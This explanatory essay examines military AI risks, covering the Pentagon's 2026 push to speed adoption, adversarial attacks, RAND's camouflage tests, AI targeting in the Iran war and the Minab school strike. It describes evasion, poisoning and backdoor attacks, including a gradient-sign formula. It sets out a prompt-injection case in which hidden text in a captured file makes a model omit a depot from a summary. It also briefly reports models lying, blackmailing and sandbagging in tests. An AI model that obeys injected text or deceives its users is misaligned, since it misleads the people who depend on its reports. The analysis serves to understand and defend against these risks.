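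In January, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He also ordered the creation of a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and told officials to make it possible to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

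Hegseth argues that commercial AI improves so quickly that a long approval process leaves troops with models that are months or years old. He says newer models are also more robust. He wants to give operators AI, collect feedback within days and update it faster than an enemy can adapt. This makes sense for software that drafts reports, where mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. It is much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets, where the first mistake may kill someone. Operators will also learn little from everyday use about how a model would behave in a rare crisis with another nuclear power.

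The strategy partly confirms Scharre's fear. Hegseth calls military AI a race and gives that as a reason to accept more risk. He also uses the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had urged governments to avoid. But his stated reasons for the cuts to the testing office were cost and efficiency. A race to the bottom also requires other countries to lower their standards in response, and neither Scharre nor the Pentagon's critics have shown that China or Russia has done so.

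Testing was also inadequate before Hegseth arrived. In 2019 the research organisation RAND found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", as Scharre noted in his article.

### Scharre's position in 2026

In his March essay, Scharre praised the strategy's focus on speed and said the Pentagon needed to adopt AI faster. He blamed the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, and called it a fallacy to blame policies or worries about ethics. He also said that assurance, the work of establishing that AI does what its users intend, "will need to catch up".

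He was milder here than in 2021, when he called better testing the most important step defence leaders could take in the near term and criticised officials for stressing speed in ways that might undermine safety. The 2026 essay does not mention the cuts to the testing office or Hegseth's description of testing as a source of blockers.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, largely supports Scharre's diagnosis. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, blames entrenched culture, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. He would modernise testing rather than eliminate it, partly because troops will not use systems they do not trust. The Patriot's history supports this point about trust. The US military effectively took the system offline after its second fratricide, a decision Scharre attributes to a loss of trust.

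In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had removed barriers to adopting AI, which they thought was overdue, but still lacked enough capacity to evaluate what it was adopting. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four priorities but did not name an office to do the work or direct any money to it, even though the military had already used a language model to help select targets in Iran. The Pentagon had also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects.

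### Confidence-building measures and their drawbacks

Even if one state tested an autonomous boat thoroughly, another would not know what the boat was going to do. Horowitz and Scharre therefore examined confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce the risk of unintended war, such as notification, transparency or a hotline. They took as examples the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963 and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres between the US and Soviet navies. They offered their proposals as ideas for further study, not firm recommendations.

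States could agree on standards for testing military AI, or at least publish an outline of how they test it. Nobody could enforce the standards or verify that states followed them. If the standards worked, they would also make rivals' weapons more effective, so each government would have to decide whether it feared a rival's reliable AI more than accidents caused by the rival's unreliable AI.

Of the proposals, an "international autonomous incidents agreement", with rules of the road for uncrewed ships and aircraft, would help most at the reef. Other countries can see how a boat behaves even though they cannot inspect its code. If A and B had agreed on a warning signal, A could have programmed its boat to recognise it. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued in 2020 for such measures between China and the United States.

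But states tend to abandon rules that put them at a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the existing rules for attacking ships without surfacing and exposing themselves, and the rules collapsed. The United States and China have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents have continued.

States could also mark autonomous vessels with paint, lights or radio signals. The cutter's captain would then have known that nobody was aboard to understand a warning shot. But governments might mark vessels falsely, and even an honest mark could mislead if a vessel switched between modes. In 2003 a Patriot commander lost track of his own batteries' mode. An honest mark would also show an enemy which vessels to try behavioural hacking on.

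Keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or airliner routes, would prevent some incidents. But the areas where this would help most are often disputed territory, and a government might fear that keeping its autonomous boats away would weaken its claim.

Horowitz and Scharre considered an agreement requiring that people make every decision to launch nuclear weapons. Some governments might refuse because they want a system that would retaliate automatically if a surprise attack killed their leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one, called Perimeter. Without such a system, a government that feared a surprise attack might feel more pressure to strike first. Cheating would matter less than in most agreements, because the countries willing to sign would probably want human control anyway.

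The border agreements between India and China show roughly what such measures can achieve. They did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths.

### What states have agreed since 2021

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Horowitz ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy between 2022 and 2024, so he is not a detached judge of it. The declaration is not legally binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it, which limits its value in the encounters that worry Horowitz and Scharre most.

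President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is close to what the 2021 report suggested, and it involves the two countries whose rivalry matters most. But it does not rule out AI in early warning systems. An officer in Petrov's position might still make the decision, but trust a false alarm because it came from a usually reliable system.

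Talks on autonomous weapons in general have achieved less. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference works by consensus, so states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Horowitz was still proposing an autonomous incidents agreement in 2026.

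### Horowitz's reassessment

In his 2026 article, which is mainly about nuclear weapons, Horowitz writes that there is not yet enough evidence to say whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. He argues that AI might raise false alarms or help an attacker find an enemy's missiles, but that it might also detect a real launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think.

In 2021, he and Scharre warned that autonomous systems would limit leaders' choices in a crisis. He now adds that leaders know this and dislike it, so they have good reason to keep such systems away from nuclear decisions. He expects countries that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI, while more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be more tempted to take them.

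The danger may also change over time. Horowitz suggests that armed forces trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally learn how far to trust it. Automation bias does the most harm in the first stage. He bases this pattern on theory and examples from other technologies, not on measurements of military AI, and admits that some technologies do not follow it.

Horowitz's reassurance rests partly on the claim that modern militaries test their systems strictly. That may be true of nuclear weapons, where the reasons for caution are strongest, but GAO's findings make it harder to assume for other American weapons. He himself thinks the risk is greatest when armed forces are so enthusiastic about an algorithm that they deploy it before researchers have solved its main safety problems.

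## From 2023: deceiving military AI, from image recognition to language models

Researchers have still not found a reliable way to stop an enemy from deceiving a machine learning system. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre illustrates the problem with a story about eight US Marines.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was developing a system to warn troops in a city when someone approached them. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that the system detected none of the eight Marines, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells his account. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and one held a fir tree in front of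 him. Another two hid under a cardboard box and, Root recalled, giggled the whole time.

The system recognised people who were walking because its training data showed people walking. Engineers call this problem distributional shift, which occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it learned from. It is a form of brittleness that an enemy can also cause on purpose, and it can be harder to find than the F-22's date-line fault because it can occur even when the code is correct.

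The story is weak evidence about how often such systems fail, because it concerns one prototype on one day and rests on a participant's memory. Nobody tested a human sentry the same way, though a sentry would presumably have heard the Marines laughing. The Marines had also spent six days with the system, which few enemies could do. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023, and models trained on more varied images should cope better with a somersault. He argues that people will keep inventing tricks that are missing from the training data.

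### How an adversarial example works

The Marines improvised, but an attacker can also calculate an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. In a 2015 study, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune repeatedly altered images, keeping the changes that made an image recognition network more confident. The resulting patterns meant nothing to people, but the network labelled them as familiar objects, in some cases with over 99.6 percent confidence. Such a network has to divide its confidence among a fixed set of labels, so a high figure means that one label scored higher than the others, even if the image resembles nothing in the training data.

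An attacker usually wants to disguise a real object. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each number would increase the model's error, then changes each one slightly in that direction. One standard method uses the formula x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where x is the original image, ε is the size of the change and ∇L is the rate at which the error changes with each number.

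A simplified example shows why tiny changes are enough. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose the score for the correct label is a weighted sum of them, and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker shifts every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 3. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.1. A person would probably not notice either change.

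### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

This kind of attack, called evasion, fools a finished model without altering it. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a vehicle.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What it helps to know |
|---|---|---|
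| Evasion | Only what the sensor will see or hear | The model's design, or a similar model to practise on |
| Data poisoning | The training data | Where the developers get their data |
| Backdoor | The training data or the model itself, and later its input | How to add the trigger without harming normal performance |

Evasion requires the least access, since any army can repaint its own vehicles. Poisoning is harder if the developers use secret, carefully checked images, and easier if they collect text from the public internet. A backdoor may be the hardest to find by testing, because the model can pass every test that does not include the trigger, while a badly poisoned model will probably score poorly.

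### RAND's tests

In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether evasion would work in the field. They imagined US forces using AI to search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, and asked whether the enemy could hide it.

They first tested attacks on a computer, against a simple model that classified 73 percent of small images correctly. An attacker who knew everything about the model could cut that to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to develop the attack on a substitute model, could still cut it to 18 percent, so secrecy gave little protection. But these attacks changed pixels directly, and an enemy with enough access to the system to do that could do worse things.

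For a physical test, the team drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns, calculated with full knowledge of the three detection models, to the Jeep and laid some on the ground. The patterns had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests. In the desert, they confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. The team estimated that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work against a high-flying aircraft.

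They also calculated that even if a pattern fooled the AI 99 percent of the time, the AI would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes 30 video frames per second and errors that are independent from one frame to the next. Assuming independence favors the side using the AI, because successive frames look almost the same and a pattern that fools the model in one will often fool it in the next.

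Cruder methods often worked better. In tests on recordings of Mandarin speakers, a sophisticated attack reduced the accuracy of a speaker identification system from 82 to 70 percent. Adding static reduced it to 56 percent, and lowering the sampling rate, which discards some of the sound, reduced it to 32 percent. In a radar simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detection model's score from 57 to 32, but retraining the model raised it to 56.

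Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. One of their reasons was that an enemy often has cheaper and better options, which is consistent with the Marines' story, since a cardboard box costs very little. They did not study decoys, which make a system see something that isn't there, or attacks delivered by hacking. They also expected audio attacks to improve.

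Their main remedy is to combine several kinds of sensor, since a painted pattern will not fool a radar. But different sensors can fail at the same time. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, two of its three sensor systems had failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. The car's software also discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her.

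### Camouflage in Ukraine and Maven's accuracy

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that ordinary camouflage still works. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone (2026) that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Air Force Times version). He is one developer describing his own field, but he has seen such systems used in combat.

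The same article reports that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published these figures in 2024, so Maven may be more accurate now. They still show that a system can be much less accurate than its average in the conditions an enemy might choose for an attack.

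### The stricter view

In a 2018 white paper, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, advised armed forces to avoid machine learning wherever an enemy can influence the input, until researchers understand such attacks better and can defend against them. It wanted AI kept out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work, and suggested logistics, equipment repair and cyber defence as alternative uses. Scharre commented on a draft, but his own advice is less strict.

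EFF's rule is simple and covers attacks that RAND left out, but it is very broad. A military can hardly gather intelligence on an enemy using only data the enemy cannot influence. Human analysts also have to work with data the enemy can influence, and camouflage exists to fool them. The case for the rule therefore depends on machines being easier to fool than people, or on their mistakes spreading further. The old Maven figures give some support to the first point, and Scharre's argument about identical weapons failing together supports the second.

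### Language models and agents

Language models give an enemy new ways to deceive, and they can mislead their users even when no enemy interferes. In his March 2026 essay for CNAS, Scharre warned that a model might make things up or select the intelligence that confirms what analysts already believe about an enemy. Such selection could be harder to catch than an invented fact, because every item may be true and people have little reason to check a report they agree with. Kane and Chaudhry add that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage automation bias.

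An enemy can exploit a language model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. The model receives both the user's request and the documents as text, so it may treat part of a document as an instruction. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise the files on a captured laptop. One file contains a line, in white letters on a white page, with an instruction to leave out a certain depot. If the model follows it, the analyst gets a clear summary with no sign that anything is missing.

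An enemy can also plant false data that contains no instructions. Scharre compares such data to "cognitive land mines". For example, fake delivery records might suggest that a missile unit has moved. Armies have long planted false papers for human analysts to find, but a language model can read far more of them than an analyst can, and several copies of the same model may be misled by the same one.

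RAND's reassuring results do not apply to these attacks, because a sentence in a captured file reaches the model intact, while a printed pattern becomes harder to see as the camera moves away. The enemy still has to guess which files the model will read and how closely people will check its work.

The consequences could be greater with AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. A hidden instruction could change a supply order, for example, and not just a summary. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026), Scharre expected militaries to adopt agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations.

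His March essay uses two cyber weapons to illustrate how far such harm could spread. Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries by his account, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, a Russian worm released in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. The comparison supports Lewis's case for setting limits in advance, though neither weapon was an AI agent.

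Scharre's final concern is that a model might deceive its own users. In tests, models have lied, attempted blackmail and deliberately performed below their ability. He calls this a new kind of insider threat. He was less worried in *Four Battlegrounds*, where he wrote that people "needn't fear robots rising up", at least not soon. *Book review*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes that passage and faults him for not considering where rapid progress in AI might lead. An untrustworthy assistant is a much smaller danger than a robot revolt, but Scharre's view is now somewhat closer to his critic's.

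### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days and used AI to help plan the attacks. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Maven had included Anthropic's language model, Claude, since late 2024.

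Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that the military used it through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The difference matters because an analyst can check a summary against the original document, but would find it harder to notice a target that a model has ranked too high.

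Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. How much that assurance means depends on how long they have for each decision. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each needed a ten-minute check, the checks would take about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, a rate that Kane and Chaudhry say Maven has since reached, it would take about 104 people. Careful review is therefore possible at these speeds, but only with enough staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

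### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, most of them children. An official told NPR that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). UN-backed experts later concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, not a nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). As of that report, in mid-September, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

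There is strong evidence that the intelligence was outdated. The building had once been part of a military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of one. Officers reportedly used the data to set the missile's coordinates without checking recent images, according to Just Security. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls this a failure to take all feasible precautions. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen partly because the military's computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN senior officials had ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence.

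It is unresolved whether AI contributed. Albergotti's sources blamed people, and he thought the compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But these sources spoke in March, before the investigation was complete. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated list but also calls AI's role unclear.

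Lawfare blames the Defense Department, not the use of AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can make faulty intelligence more harmful even if the AI did not create it. Both could be right. A model that receives only an outdated label may repeat it faster and more persuasively than a person would. But a model asked to find reasons not to strike might have found the school's website, much as Scharre wanted AI to help an officer in Petrov's position question an alarm. Based on what is known, Minab was not a case of enemy deception, and nobody has shown that it was a case of AI brittleness.

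### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Around the start of the war, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a public dispute over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted access without the company's restrictions, while Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and barred it from military work.

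Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not prevent every failure that worries Scharre. A system like Maven can mislead the people who approve its targets even if it never fires a weapon itself. In his Foreign Policy article, Scharre wrote that the dangers went beyond autonomous weapons.

The dispute also increased how much testing the Pentagon needs to do. On 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, it increased the number of companies whose advanced models it allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight, without expanding its evaluation capacity to match. Tests of Claude reveal little about how another company's model will respond to a hidden instruction, so each model needs its own tests. Using several models could make it harder for an enemy to fool them all with one trick, but their developers train them on much of the same public text.
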